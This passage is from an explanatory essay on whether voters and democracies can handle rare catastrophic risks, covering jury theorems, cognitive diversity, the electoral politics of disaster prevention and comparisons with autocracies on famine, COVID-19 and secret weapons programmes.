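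Treating the shared information as fixed does not rescue the theorem. The votes may well be independent given that information, but voters must also be right more often than wrong given the same information, and they will not be when it misleads them. Dietrich (2008) examined several ways of defining the probabilities and found none that justifies both of Condorcet's premises at once. A revised theorem no longer implies that very large groups are infallible. For such a group, the probability of a correct majority equals the probability that the shared information favors the right answer, plus half the probability that it favors neither answer.

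This limit matters more for global catastrophes than for ordinary risks. In Hertwig's experiment, people who learned by pressing buttons often missed the rare loss, but each had a separate sample, so a group could have estimated its probability well by pooling results. Voters all have the same world history to learn from. If no engineered pandemic has occurred, every voter has the same uneventful experience, and pooling those experiences provides no new information.

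### The miracle of aggregation

A related argument doesn't assume that most voters are competent. If uninformed people vote at random, their mistakes cancel out and the informed minority decides the election. Political scientists call this the miracle of aggregation. Suppose that 10% of voters know the right answer and the other 90% vote by coin toss. The correct side then gets about 55% of the vote (10% + 45%) and, in a large electorate, is almost certain to win.

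The argument fails if uninformed voters tend to choose the wrong side. The table shows how often they must be right for the correct side to reach half the vote.

| Share of voters who are informed | Accuracy the others need |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44.4% |
| 5% | 47.4% |
| 2% | 49.0% |
| 1% | 49.5% |

Informed voters can overcome a fairly strong bias among the rest when they make up 10% of the electorate, but a bias of half a percentage point is enough to defeat them when they make up only 1%. The informed share is probably very small for subjects such as laboratory safety or the control of advanced AI, so a small bias among the other voters could decide the outcome.

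In an essay with the same title as the book, Caplan argues that such biases are common. In one survey, 41% of Americans thought foreign aid was among the two largest items in the federal budget, while only 14% named Social Security, which is far larger. In another, 47% of the public thought too many immigrants was a major reason the economy was not doing better, while 80% of economists said it was no reason at all. The gap between economists and the public narrowed only slightly when Caplan adjusted for income, job security and other differences. The budget question is the stronger evidence, because anyone can look up the answer.

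Caplan also cites research that found systematic errors in the public's beliefs about toxic chemicals and cancer, which are closer to technological risk. But in those cases the public overestimated the danger of familiar products, so the errors do not show whether voters overestimate or underestimate unfamiliar dangers. The graduates' forecasts of extinction show how large a shared error can be. Their forecasts depended heavily on the response format, and averaging more answers within either format would not have revealed this.

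### The case for diverse crowds

The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2012) defends democracy on different grounds in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*. She argues that a group's intelligence depends on both its members' individual ability and their cognitive diversity, meaning the variety of ways in which they see and interpret a problem. Including more people is the simplest way to add variety, so it is often worth doing even if it somewhat lowers the group's average ability. The same argument favours choosing representatives by lottery. Landemore thinks it applies especially to politics, because nobody knows in advance which problems will arise and whose knowledge will be useful.

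For predictions, the argument rests on an identity:

(error of the group's average)² = average squared error of the individuals − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance of the individual guesses from the group's average. The table applies it to pairs of people who are guessing a probability that is really 10%.

| The two guesses | Average squared error | Diversity | Squared error of the group's average |
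|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 12% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 4% and 6% | 26 | 1 | 25 |
| 0% and 12% | 52 | 36 | 16 |

The first pair does well because one guess is too low and the other too high. The second pair shares an error, so averaging hardly helps. The third pair is the most diverse but does worse than the first because its extra diversity comes from a worse guess. Romaniega (2023) makes a general version of this objection to Landemore in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, arguing that one cannot assume individual errors stay the same when diversity increases.

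Her argument about solving problems relies on a result by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their computer simulation, simple programs searched a circle of 2,000 positions for the one with the highest value. Each program had three step lengths between 1 and 20, moved whenever a step led to a higher value, and stopped when none did. Of the 6,840 possible programs, ten chosen at random did better as a team than the ten that were best individually. In the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* (2004), Page explained that the best problem solvers tend to think alike, so they may all get stuck in the same place.

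Romaniega gives a small example of how this works. A problem has four possible answers, a to d, each better than the last. The best solver can improve a to b and c to d, but cannot improve b. A weaker solver can only improve b to c. Starting from a, two copies of the best solver stop at b, but the best solver and the weaker one together reach d.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which they summed up as "diversity trumps ability". The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argues that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. It assumes that no solver always finds the best answer, that for every answer short of the best, some solver can improve on it, and that many copies of one solver do no better than a single copy. It follows immediately that a group with every type of solver beats a group of copies of the best solver.

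Thompson illustrates this with six types of solver and a die. Fifty throws will very probably produce at least one solver of each type. Picking the best fifty solvers from 10,000 throws will very probably produce fifty copies of the best type. The first group does better, but it contains the best type as well as the others. The comparison doesn't apply to fifty real experts, who differ from one another and can divide up the work.

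Thompson also repeated the simulation. Random teams did beat the best individuals, but teams chosen for maximum diversity by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median of 200 random teams. Thompson concludes that randomness explains the result better than diversity.

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* replies that most of Thompson's criticisms are mistaken or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but accepts that the point about randomness is valuable. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates and analyzes the models, and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. The theorem can therefore be valid without showing much about electorates.

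It assumes that all the solvers agree on which of two answers is better, and that none of them ever makes an answer worse. This assumption is particularly doubtful for existential risk. People repairing a machine can come close to meeting it because they can test each suggestion. Participants in the forecasting tournament could not test their estimates for 2100, and months of argument did little to bring those estimates closer together.

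Landemore concedes that diversity gives no protection against biases that everyone shares. She thinks the worst case is implausible in a free society, because voters would have to be both inaccurate and alike in their thinking. But they may be both when the danger is remote. For example, voters who think very differently about taxes may all have heard of a pathogen from the same few news stories.

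### Choosing whom to trust

Voters may not need to understand dangerous technology if they can recognise someone who does. A patient can choose a good doctor without studying medicine, and a voter can follow a scientific academy, a campaign group or a party. Downs saw party ideologies as this kind of shortcut, letting people vote without studying every policy. Such shortcuts work well when experts agree. Few voters could calculate an asteroid's orbit, but they can rely on astronomers, who can check each other's predictions.

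When voters defer to experts, their errors become less independent, but that is an advantage if the experts are reliable. In the opinion-leader model, a majority that follows a leader who is right 90% of the time is also right about 90% of the time.

Deferring to experts becomes difficult when they disagree, as AI safety researchers and people in industry did about catastrophic risks in Field's survey. Voters then have to choose which group to follow, and Condorcet's conditions apply to that choice too. Voters must be better than chance at picking the right experts, and must not all be misled by the same signals, such as fame or party loyalty. Each voter's incentive to choose carefully is still worth about one cent.

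Interested parties can also influence the choice. Downs pointed out that persuaders provide only the facts that favour their side, so they can mislead people without saying anything false. People with more money can spread their chosen facts more widely. A company that sells a risky technology has strong reasons to publicise the experts who consider it safe, and campaigners have reasons to publicise the most alarmed ones.

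People can usually identify bad advisers by their results eventually, but rare dangers give very little feedback. Suppose one party's policy carries a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of catastrophe and another's carries a 1-in-2,500 risk. Over a four-year term, the first has a 99.6% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the second has a 99.8% chance. Voters who judge the parties by what happened will almost always see no catastrophe under either one.

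### Which assumptions researchers can measure

Once an electorate has a few thousand voters, its size matters little for decisions about rare, technical dangers. The outcome depends mainly on whether the information voters share supports the right choice and, when it doesn't, on which way uninformed voters lean.

Researchers can measure shared errors by asking a large sample many two-option questions with known answers, for example about past laboratory accidents or nuclear near misses. If 10,001 people are each right with probability 0.51 and their errors are independent, the share of correct answers should be between 50% and 52% on nearly every question. If the share is 55% on some questions and 45% on others, people are making the same mistakes. The answers would also show whether people do better than chance, and which way they err when they don't.

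A similar test could measure how well people choose which experts to trust. Researchers could show people the arguments and qualifications of experts who disagreed about a question that has since been settled, and ask which expert they would have trusted. The tournament's 38 resolved questions offer some material for this.

Paying people for correct answers could help separate the two theories of voter error. If a reward improves their answers before they have had time to look anything up, they probably knew better and were indulging a pleasant belief. If their answers improve only when they have time to study, they were ignorant.

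None of these tests can measure how accurate voters are about extinction. As with the tournament's forecasters, a good record on questions with known answers would not show that the public was right about the chance of extinction by 2100.

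## Whether elections reward or punish prevention

A politician can have good reasons to neglect a rare disaster even if every voter knows exactly how likely it is. The cost of prevention is certain to come during the current term, but the disaster probably won't happen that soon. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of it happening in a four-year term is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. At 0.1% a year, it is about 0.4%.

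Suppose that a government loses 10 percentage points of the vote if a disaster happens while it is in office, and that a prevention programme would halve the yearly risk. The last column shows how many percentage points the programme saves the government on average.

| Yearly chance | Chance within a four-year term | Chance within 50 years | Vote share saved per term by halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
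| 1% | 3.9% | 39% | 0.2 points |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 4.9% | 0.02 points |

A politician who thinks only of the next election would do better to reject the programme if its taxes or regulations drive away more than one voter in 500, even when the country has a 39% chance of suffering the disaster within 50 years. Fear of being voted out after a disaster gives no incentive to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to vote. But politicians also care about things other than the next election, and parties outlast a single term. Voters could also change politicians' incentives by rewarding prevention before a disaster happens.

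### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters reward spending on disaster relief and preparedness. They combined county records of votes, disaster damage and federal spending for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending came after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, while preparedness spending came beforehand and covered things like flood control, emergency planning and firefighter training. The researchers compared each county's votes across elections and adjusted for national swings, so a county's lasting political loyalties could not explain the result.

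Voters rewarded relief spending. An increase from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for every $27,000. The same increase in preparedness spending was associated with a change of −0.23 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.6 to +0.1. Preparedness spending may therefore have had no effect or lost the party a few votes, but it is very unlikely to have gained as many as relief did.

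Federal spending shifted toward relief, as these incentives would suggest. In the three years before the 1988 election, the government spent $5.00 per person on relief and $1.41 on preparedness. Before the 2004 election, it spent $68.18 on relief and $0.53 on preparedness, or $3.55 including grants to fire departments that were mostly a response to terrorism. Votes may not be the only reason, since officials told Healy and Malhotra that the shift came partly from criticism of the government for failing to help victims of an earthquake in 1989 and a hurricane in 1992.

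Neglecting preparedness was probably expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more preparedness spending over two four-year cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was about $49 million. The extra preparedness cost about $6.7 million, so each dollar returned roughly $7. The return rises to about $15 when benefits in later cycles are included, assuming 4% annual interest and 6% annual depreciation of the investments.

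Later writers often cite the $15 figure without mentioning its uncertainty. Considering only the margin of error on the 0.105%, the first-cycle return could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and the next project may achieve less if governments start with the most urgent ones. But even the bottom of the range exceeds the cost, so the study is fairly good evidence that policy was worse than it could have been.

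Healy and Malhotra also examined why voters gave no credit for preparedness. Voters ignored even projects that the government started and finished within one term, so delay does not seem to explain it. They did not reward larger projects either. Relief spending won votes when the money went directly to individuals, but not when it paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris. Since 99.6% of preparedness spending also paid for shared benefits, voters may have been rewarding only payments to themselves. The researchers had no measure of news coverage, so they could not test whether voters had heard of the preparedness projects.

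A disaster somewhere else can make voters willing to pay for prevention. Experts called the risk of flooding in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, and Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. Support reached 67% in Los Angeles County, which most of the projects would not directly protect.

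Healy and Malhotra suspect that such effects fade. They point out that 30% of New Orleans residents named flood defences as a rebuilding priority in 2006, compared with 2% in 2008. But the first survey counted people's top two priorities and the second only their top concern, so part of the fall comes from the change in the question.

### Support without credit

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short reply that election results cannot show what voters want, because people cannot reward spending they have never heard about. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Prevention also had majority support among Republicans and among people with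 little trust in government.

The researchers then described a governor running for re-election and asked people how likely they were to vote for the governor, who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, or refused to do so. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. It also raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

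People may say this in a survey without voting that way, so Gilens and colleagues also searched for state ballot measures devoted to preparing for natural disasters. Legislatures put 11 to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022, and nine (82%) passed, compared with 75% of all the measures legislatures referred to voters at those elections. The sample is small, and legislators could choose to hold the vote when they expected to win, sometimes just after a disaster. Still, voters approved the costs of preparing, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they care only about relief.

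Both studies can be right. In the experiment, everybody learned what the governor had spent and why. In an ordinary election, relief makes the news because a disaster has just happened, while few people hear about a repaired levee. Rational ignorance would make this worse, since voters have little reason to look for the information. If so, voters fail to reward prevention because they rarely notice it, rather than because they don't value it, and publicity could correct this.

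There is some direct evidence that voters reward prevention when it is publicised. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters. From 1996 to 2000, the change in vote share was 1.9 points more favourable to the Democrats, who held the presidency, in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the chosen counties may have differed in other ways.

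Telling voters what prevention achieves may also help. *Ready When the Big One Comes?* reports that people opposed preparedness less when told how much damage it would prevent, while having lived through a disaster made no difference to their views. Governments can give such figures for floods because engineers have records of past floods. Nobody has comparable figures for preventing an engineered pandemic, so voters would have to take any official's figures largely on trust.

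### How rational voters can get too little prevention

Distrust can block prevention even when voters make no mistakes. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model of elections in which voters are fully rational but politicians know their own motives better than voters do. In the model, voters are certain that incumbents underspend on prevention, but still re-elect them at very high rates.

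A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 70% of politicians are honest and 30% would profit personally from prevention contracts. The proposed project is useful in 40% of cases and a waste of money in the rest, and voters cannot tell which. Honest politicians approve only useful projects, while self-serving ones approve everything.

Out of 100 politicians, 70 are honest and 30 are self-serving. The money is spent by 28 of the honest ones (40%) and all of the self-serving ones, so a politician who spends has a 48% chance of being honest (28 of 58). An unknown challenger has a 70% chance of being honest, so voters should choose the challenger. A politician who refuses to spend is certain to be honest and deserves re-election.

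Honest politicians foresee this too, so those who want to keep their jobs turn down even useful projects. Self-serving politicians do the same if they value another term more than the contracts. Then nobody spends, so voters learn nothing about a politician from a refusal to spend and have no reason to prefer a challenger. They keep re-electing incumbents even though they know that useful projects are not getting built. A politician who did spend would look corrupt, because corrupt politicians have the most to gain from spending.

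These voters already know how large the danger is, so more accurate beliefs about it would not help them. They need a way to tell useful projects from wasteful ones, which an auditor they trusted could provide. Telling them apart is probably harder for dangerous technology than for floods, because voters can at least look at a levee, whereas very few people can judge whether a safety test of an AI system is worth its price.

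Some evidence supports the model's main assumption. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes research by the political scientist Talbot Andrews and colleagues on how voters lose trust when they know that leaders can benefit personally from the policies they support. But when Gilens and colleagues asked people to rate reasons for putting relief before prevention, they rated the risk of corruption lower than several others. Corruption may matter more to people when they judge a particular politician than when they judge prevention in general.

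### Doubt and impatience

Experiments on other long-term policies also point to distrust. Jacobs and Matthews (2008), in *Does Timing Matter?*, asked 1,067 American adults about a reform of Social Security, the federal pension programme, that would raise taxes and trim benefits immediately to avoid larger tax rises and cuts later. They randomly told each person that the programme would run into financial trouble in 5, 10 or 40 years if nothing changed.

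Support fell as the benefits moved further away. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.10 higher when the trouble was 5 years off than when it was 40 years off, and the sample average was only 0.40. The effect of delay may be larger than this, because people in the 40-year group gave a median answer of 20 years when asked afterwards about the delay.

The effect depended on trust. People who trusted the government to use money wisely showed no detectable preference for the earlier benefit, while people with little trust were very sensitive to the delay. In a later summary, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), Jacobs and Matthews add that the effect of delay shrank when they reassured people that the reform was simple bookkeeping and easy to carry out.

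*Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), the journal article on the experiment, concludes that much of the bias towards the present comes from doubt about whether the policy will work and whether later politicians will keep the promise. It found little evidence of impatience, meaning a preference for having the same benefit sooner. The study gives no percentage for each cause, but if delay made no difference to trusting people, impatience can't explain much, because they have as much reason to be impatient as anyone else. Since the researchers could not assign trust at random, some other trait of trusting people might account for part of the result.

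Voters can heavily discount future benefits simply because they doubt that a policy will last. Suppose each election brings a 10% chance that the new government will abandon the policy. A benefit one election away then has a 90% chance of arriving, while the same benefit ten elections away has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰). Even a perfectly patient citizen should value the distant benefit at less than half of the near one, and would therefore look short-sighted in a poll.

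The evidence that voters are not especially impatient is firmer than the evidence that political trust affects their patience. A later experiment with policies whose benefits arrive only after several elections also found people less impatient than scholars often assume, but political trust did not change how they responded to the delay.

If doubt is the main obstacle, politicians might overcome it by choosing who manages the money. *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2015), which summarises three more experiments, reports how people responded to a proposed fuel tax increase to repair roads and bridges. Support was one-third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would run the programme than when Congress would. Among conservatives, support was twice as high with local governments in charge as with Congress.

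In the other two experiments, people were more willing to pay when the law reserved the money for its stated purpose in a separate fund. Giving the decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to reassure them. Bodies meant to make politicians think further ahead may therefore fail to win over taxpayers if they offer only independence from elections.

### Sharks and blind punishment

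The opening calculation assumed that voters punish a government for a disaster on its watch. Some political scientists think they do so even when the government could have done nothing about it. In the best-known case, sharks killed four people on the New Jersey coast in the summer of 1916. Tourists stayed away, and resorts had vacancy rates of 75% at the height of the season. President Woodrow Wilson won re-election that November, but his vote share in the four counties that depended on beach tourism was about 3 percentage points lower than results elsewhere in the state predicted. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels call it blind retrospection when voters who are suffering punish whoever is in office.

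Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, checked the claim against all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States from 1872 to 2012. On average, the president's party did 0.5 points worse in the county where an attack happened, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. They then compared coastal and inland counties in nearly 600 cases where no shark had attacked anyone. The gap was at least as large as in New Jersey in 1916 in 32% of these cases, and it was statistically significant by the usual test in 27%, although a sound test would give a significant result only about 5% of the time.

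In *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* (2018), Achen and Bartels answer that they never expected an ordinary shark attack to move votes. The 1916 attacks did large economic damage, and people explicitly blamed Wilson for not dealing with them. Achen and Bartels also argue that Fowler and Hall get weaker results for New Jersey because they ignore its political history, for instance by counting a county of docks and warehouses as a beach resort.

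These objections to the national comparison are fair, but they don't answer the evidence from the 600 cases without sharks. Achen and Bartels say those cases show only that many things influence elections. But if coastal counties often swing by 3 points for other reasons, one such swing is weak evidence that sharks affected the vote. *Beaches or Boarding?* returned to the case as recently as February 2026.

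Achen and Bartels have better evidence that voters punish the party in power for bad weather. In their study of droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century, voters seemed to do so most of the time, though the effect varied considerably between elections. Healy and Malhotra's data offer only weak support, because disaster damage had no clear effect on the vote once they accounted for relief spending.

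Even proof that events outside a politician's control affect votes would not necessarily mean that voters are irrational. *Learning about Voter Rationality* explains that rational voters may also respond to such events. A mayor does not cause a storm, for example, but the flooding afterwards shows whether the mayor kept the drains clear. A voter who acts on that evidence is behaving sensibly, but the election result looks the same as if the voter had blamed the mayor for the storm itself.

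Blind punishment can also encourage prevention. A government that expects to lose votes after any pandemic, whoever is at fault, has a reason to make pandemics less likely. The incentive has no effect on events nobody can prevent, such as shark attacks, and voters may throw out a competent government that was unlucky. For rare catastrophes, the main weakness is that a 0.4% chance of being punished barely affects a government's decisions (see the opening table).

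### Whether politicians reason better than voters

Elected politicians might still protect the public from its own mistakes if they reasoned better than voters. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their answers with those of citizens. The politicians did no better, and on some problems they did worse. They were more inclined to keep investing in a failing project because they had already spent money on it, and they stuck more closely to whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. Their choices between risky options depended strongly on whether the wording stressed gains or losses.

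A preference for the status quo works against any new prevention programme. Reluctance to abandon past investments could help an existing programme survive, even a bad one. The problems were short and hypothetical, and real politicians have advisers and time to think, so the results are better evidence about politicians' instincts than about the decisions of whole governments. But they give little reason to expect people who have won an election to judge rare dangers better than other people do.

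Politicians can also be wrong about voters. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) found that politicians put short-term considerations first if they believe citizens want them to. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* reports a survey experiment on American state legislators and the public, in which the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. Yet Gilens and colleagues report that state legislators tend to believe their constituents care more about relief. A legislator who believes this will neglect prevention to please voters who would have supported it, and will have little reason to publicise any prevention that does happen.

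## How democracies and autocracies have handled catastrophic dangers

Voters rarely reward prevention, and politicians seem to judge risky choices no better than other people do. These weaknesses are a reason to replace democracy only if some other system does better. No government has a track record on human extinction, so researchers have to compare how governments handled smaller disasters. Democracies with a free press have a much better record on famine than autocracies. Democracies probably did at least as well as autocracies in the COVID-19 pandemic, although they did worse by official death counts. When the danger came from technology, how well governments handled it depended heavily on whether the public knew about it.

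### Famine and the free press

The best-known claim in democracy's favour comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. He contrasted India with China. India had famines until the end of British rule, the last in 1943, but Sen counted none after independence. China was in many ways doing better economically than India, yet nearly 30 million people died there between 1958 and 1961 after the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialise very rapidly. For three years, the government kept the policies that caused the famine.

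Sen's explanation combines information with accountability. Journalists and opposition politicians report hunger early, and a government that faces elections has a reason to act on the reports. Autocrats may not even hear about the problem. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) quotes Mao's later admission: "Without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below".

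The remedy is also simple. Famine mostly kills people who can no longer afford food, so a government can save them by giving them paid work. Voters only have to notice that people are starving and hold the government responsible, so their rational ignorance about farming and drought forecasts does little harm. Sen called famine the easiest case to analyse.

Later data broadly support him. In the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark*, Alex de Waal compared famines with a score for freedom of expression and found that most, especially the largest, happened where expression was heavily restricted. The foundation's *Democracy's Famine Prevention Record in Post-Colonial Africa* sorted 22 African famines by type of government. Thirteen happened in autocracies without meaningful elections, eight in autocracies with unfree elections, and one in an electoral democracy (Nigeria in 2016). None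 happened in a liberal democracy, which adds the rule of law and other safeguards to competitive elections.

The absence of famines in liberal democracies is weaker evidence than it looks, because few African countries have been liberal democracies for long. If they made up 5% of the country-years in the study, and famine were equally likely under every system, there would still be a 32% chance (0.95²²) that none of the 22 famines occurred in a liberal democracy. War also complicates the comparison, since 17 of the famines happened during conflicts.

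Critics have also found exceptions to Sen's rule. In the Indian state of Bihar, the government declared a famine in April 1967 after a severe drought. Myhrvold-Hanssen reports that registered deaths that year were 34% above the 1968 level, and that one survey found that daily food intake fell from 2,200 calories a person to nearly 1,200. Southern Sudan had a severe famine in the late 1980s, when the country had competitive elections and a free press. *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (Rubin, 2008) describes another that occurred despite a free press and strong government attention to food. Rubin blames the weak government's worsening relations with the foreign donors it depended on.

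Some of the dispute is about definitions. The African study lists Nigeria as its only democratic case, so it must either count Sudan's elected government as undemocratic or leave out the famine there. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) used a broader definition, counting even Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe as democratic for the purposes of Sen's theory because voters could remove him and newspapers would report a famine. If Sen's defenders decide which countries are democracies only after seeing where people starved, no famine can disprove his theory.

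The exceptions also suggest when accountability fails. In *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid* (2009), Plümper and Neumayer argue that any government, elected or not, may gain more support by doing nothing than by helping. Relief costs taxpayers money, and the victims may be too few to affect an election. The people of southern Sudan had too few seats in the national assembly, and the press largely ignored them. Future generations have no votes at all, so the same argument implies that elected governments will neglect them. The argument applies less to a catastrophe that could kill today's voters.

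### Deaths from COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic tested almost every government at the same time. Early studies found that autocracies had fewer deaths, and some researchers credited their power to impose lockdowns quickly. Democracies did wait until more people had died before imposing strict measures. But these studies relied on official death counts, which a government can falsify or keep low by defining a COVID-19 death narrowly.

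Excess mortality is the number of deaths from all causes minus the number expected from previous years. It avoids much of this problem because it doesn't depend on what a government chooses to call a COVID-19 death. But it also counts people who died for lack of other medical care, and it is lower when social distancing prevents deaths from influenza.

Autocracies reported fewer Covid-19 deaths per person than democracies, but they probably had more once unreported deaths are included. *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?* (Knutsen and Kolvani, 2022) compared deaths up to September 2021. The more democratic countries had reported an average of 116 deaths per 100,000 people, and the more autocratic ones 39. But an estimated 152 deaths per 100,000 went unreported in the autocracies, compared with 51 in the democracies. In Tanzania, the estimated toll was more than 1,000 times the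 official one. Counting both reported and unreported deaths, the averages were 191 per 100,000 in the autocracies and 167 in the democracies.

Two more studies used excess mortality. *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?* (Neumayer and Plümper, 2022) analysed 93 countries that published their total deaths, then a larger group that included countries whose totals the World Health Organization had to estimate. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues, 2024) studied 80 countries in 2020, before mass vaccination. It found 222 fewer excess deaths per million people for each additional point on a ten-point democracy index. The sample average was 923 excess deaths per million.

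The table converts the results to a common scale. The last column compares a country at the top of the democracy scale with one at the bottom, after adjusting for differences such as income and age. Real countries differ by less than this. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals.

| Study | Countries | Period | Difference in excess deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martín-Martín and colleagues | 80 | 2020 | 222 fewer |
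| Neumayer and Plümper, published death totals only | 93 | March 2020 to December 2021 | 235 fewer (from 470 fewer to no difference) |
| Neumayer and Plümper, with estimated totals | 158 | March 2020 to December 2021 | 116 fewer (from 263 fewer to 32 more) |
| Knutsen and Kolvani | 165 | To September 2021 | 20 fewer (from 190 fewer to 150 more) |

All four estimates favour democracy, but only the first is clearly different from zero. The advantage shrinks as researchers add countries with poor statistics. One possible reason is that the death estimates for those countries are too low. The World Health Organization's model uses official COVID-19 deaths as one of its inputs, so a government that hides deaths also lowers its estimated total. Another possible reason is that democracy saves lives mainly where the state works well, and countries with good statistics tend to have capable governments.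 Knutsen and Kolvani examined democracy and state capacity together and found that, among countries with effective administrations, democracies had fewer deaths than autocracies.

Another weakness is that their excess-death figures come from a model by *The Economist* that fills gaps in the data using 121 variables, a few of which measure democracy. Part of any link between democracy and deaths could therefore come from the model itself.

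The studies also end too early to include China's worst outbreak. China kept deaths very low for almost three years, then dropped its restrictions in December 2022 after street protests. One team of researchers estimated 1.87 million excess deaths in the following two months, far above the official count. A comparison that ended in 2023 would make China's policy look less successful, although delaying the outbreak still gave people time to get vaccinated.

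Elections do not guarantee honest figures. Karlinsky and Shayo (2026), in *Manipulation of information in times of crisis*, found more misreporting of Covid deaths where governments faced few social and institutional constraints, but also in countries that held elections during the pandemic. According to Gizmodo's *Roughly Half the World's Governments Underestimated Covid Deaths by the Millions*, the 134 countries and territories in their data reported 5.08 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, while the researchers estimated 12.47 million. An approaching election gives a government a motive to hide bad news, while courts, independent statisticians and journalists make it harder to hide.

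### Climate policy

Climate change is a closer match for long-term risk, because the costs of prevention come now, while most of the benefits come later and are shared with other countries. Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer compared 185 countries from 1990 to 2004 and found that democracies made stronger political commitments on climate change, but democracy's effect on emissions was ambiguous. One possible reason is that voters reward governments for signing treaties but punish them for raising fuel prices.

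Elections can also reverse a commitment. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, each time after a change of president. An autocrat can keep to a plan for longer, which helps only if the plan is good.

Porter and Gibbons cite the political scientist Stefan Wurster, who concluded that democracies do better than autocracies only on environmental problems that are local or "technically easy to solve". Voters who pay to clean up a polluted river benefit from it themselves, but most of the benefit of cutting one country's emissions goes to foreigners, and the same is true of many measures against existential risk.

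### Secret weapons and hidden accidents

The Soviet biological weapons programme is probably the clearest case of an autocracy creating a catastrophic danger out of public view. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Public opinion played no part in these decisions because Soviet citizens did not know the programme existed.

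The United States had also run a secret biological weapons programme, but President Richard Nixon ended its offensive work in 1969. Journalists and members of Congress had begun to criticise chemical and biological weapons, particularly after thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah. This criticism contributed to Nixon's decision, though officials also thought a country with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones.

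Secrecy contributed to both the Chernobyl disaster and the harm that followed. By 1983 Soviet specialists had learned that inserting the control rods in this type of reactor could briefly increase its power, but nobody made sure the operators understood the danger. After the explosion on 26 April 1986, officials waited about 36 hours to evacuate the nearby city of Pripyat. They told the public nothing for almost three days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation.

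Democracies have hidden nuclear dangers too. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full report of the official inquiry, and the public did not see it for 30 years. Even so, the authorities banned the sale of milk from nearby farms within days, and newspapers covered the accident. A free press could report an accident that many people had noticed, even though it could not obtain the secret report.

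Voters had even less influence over the decisions to build nuclear weapons. They did not know about these decisions, so their misperceptions cannot explain them. In 1947 a small group of British ministers approved an atomic bomb without telling the full cabinet, and Parliament learned of it more than a year later. During the war, physicists in the United States considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and destroy all life. They calculated that it would not, and the government tested the first bomb in July 1945. Hardly anyone in Congress knew about the project, let alone this possibility.

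Secrecy can also create mistaken beliefs that make policy worse. In the late 1950s many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. President Dwight Eisenhower had evidence from spy planes that cast doubt on the gap but would not publish it. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. Kennedy's government continued a large missile build-up anyway, partly because looking weak would have been politically damaging. Public opinion probably made policy worse here, because people exaggerated the Soviet threat and rewarded politicians who promised more weapons.

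### Dangers the public could see

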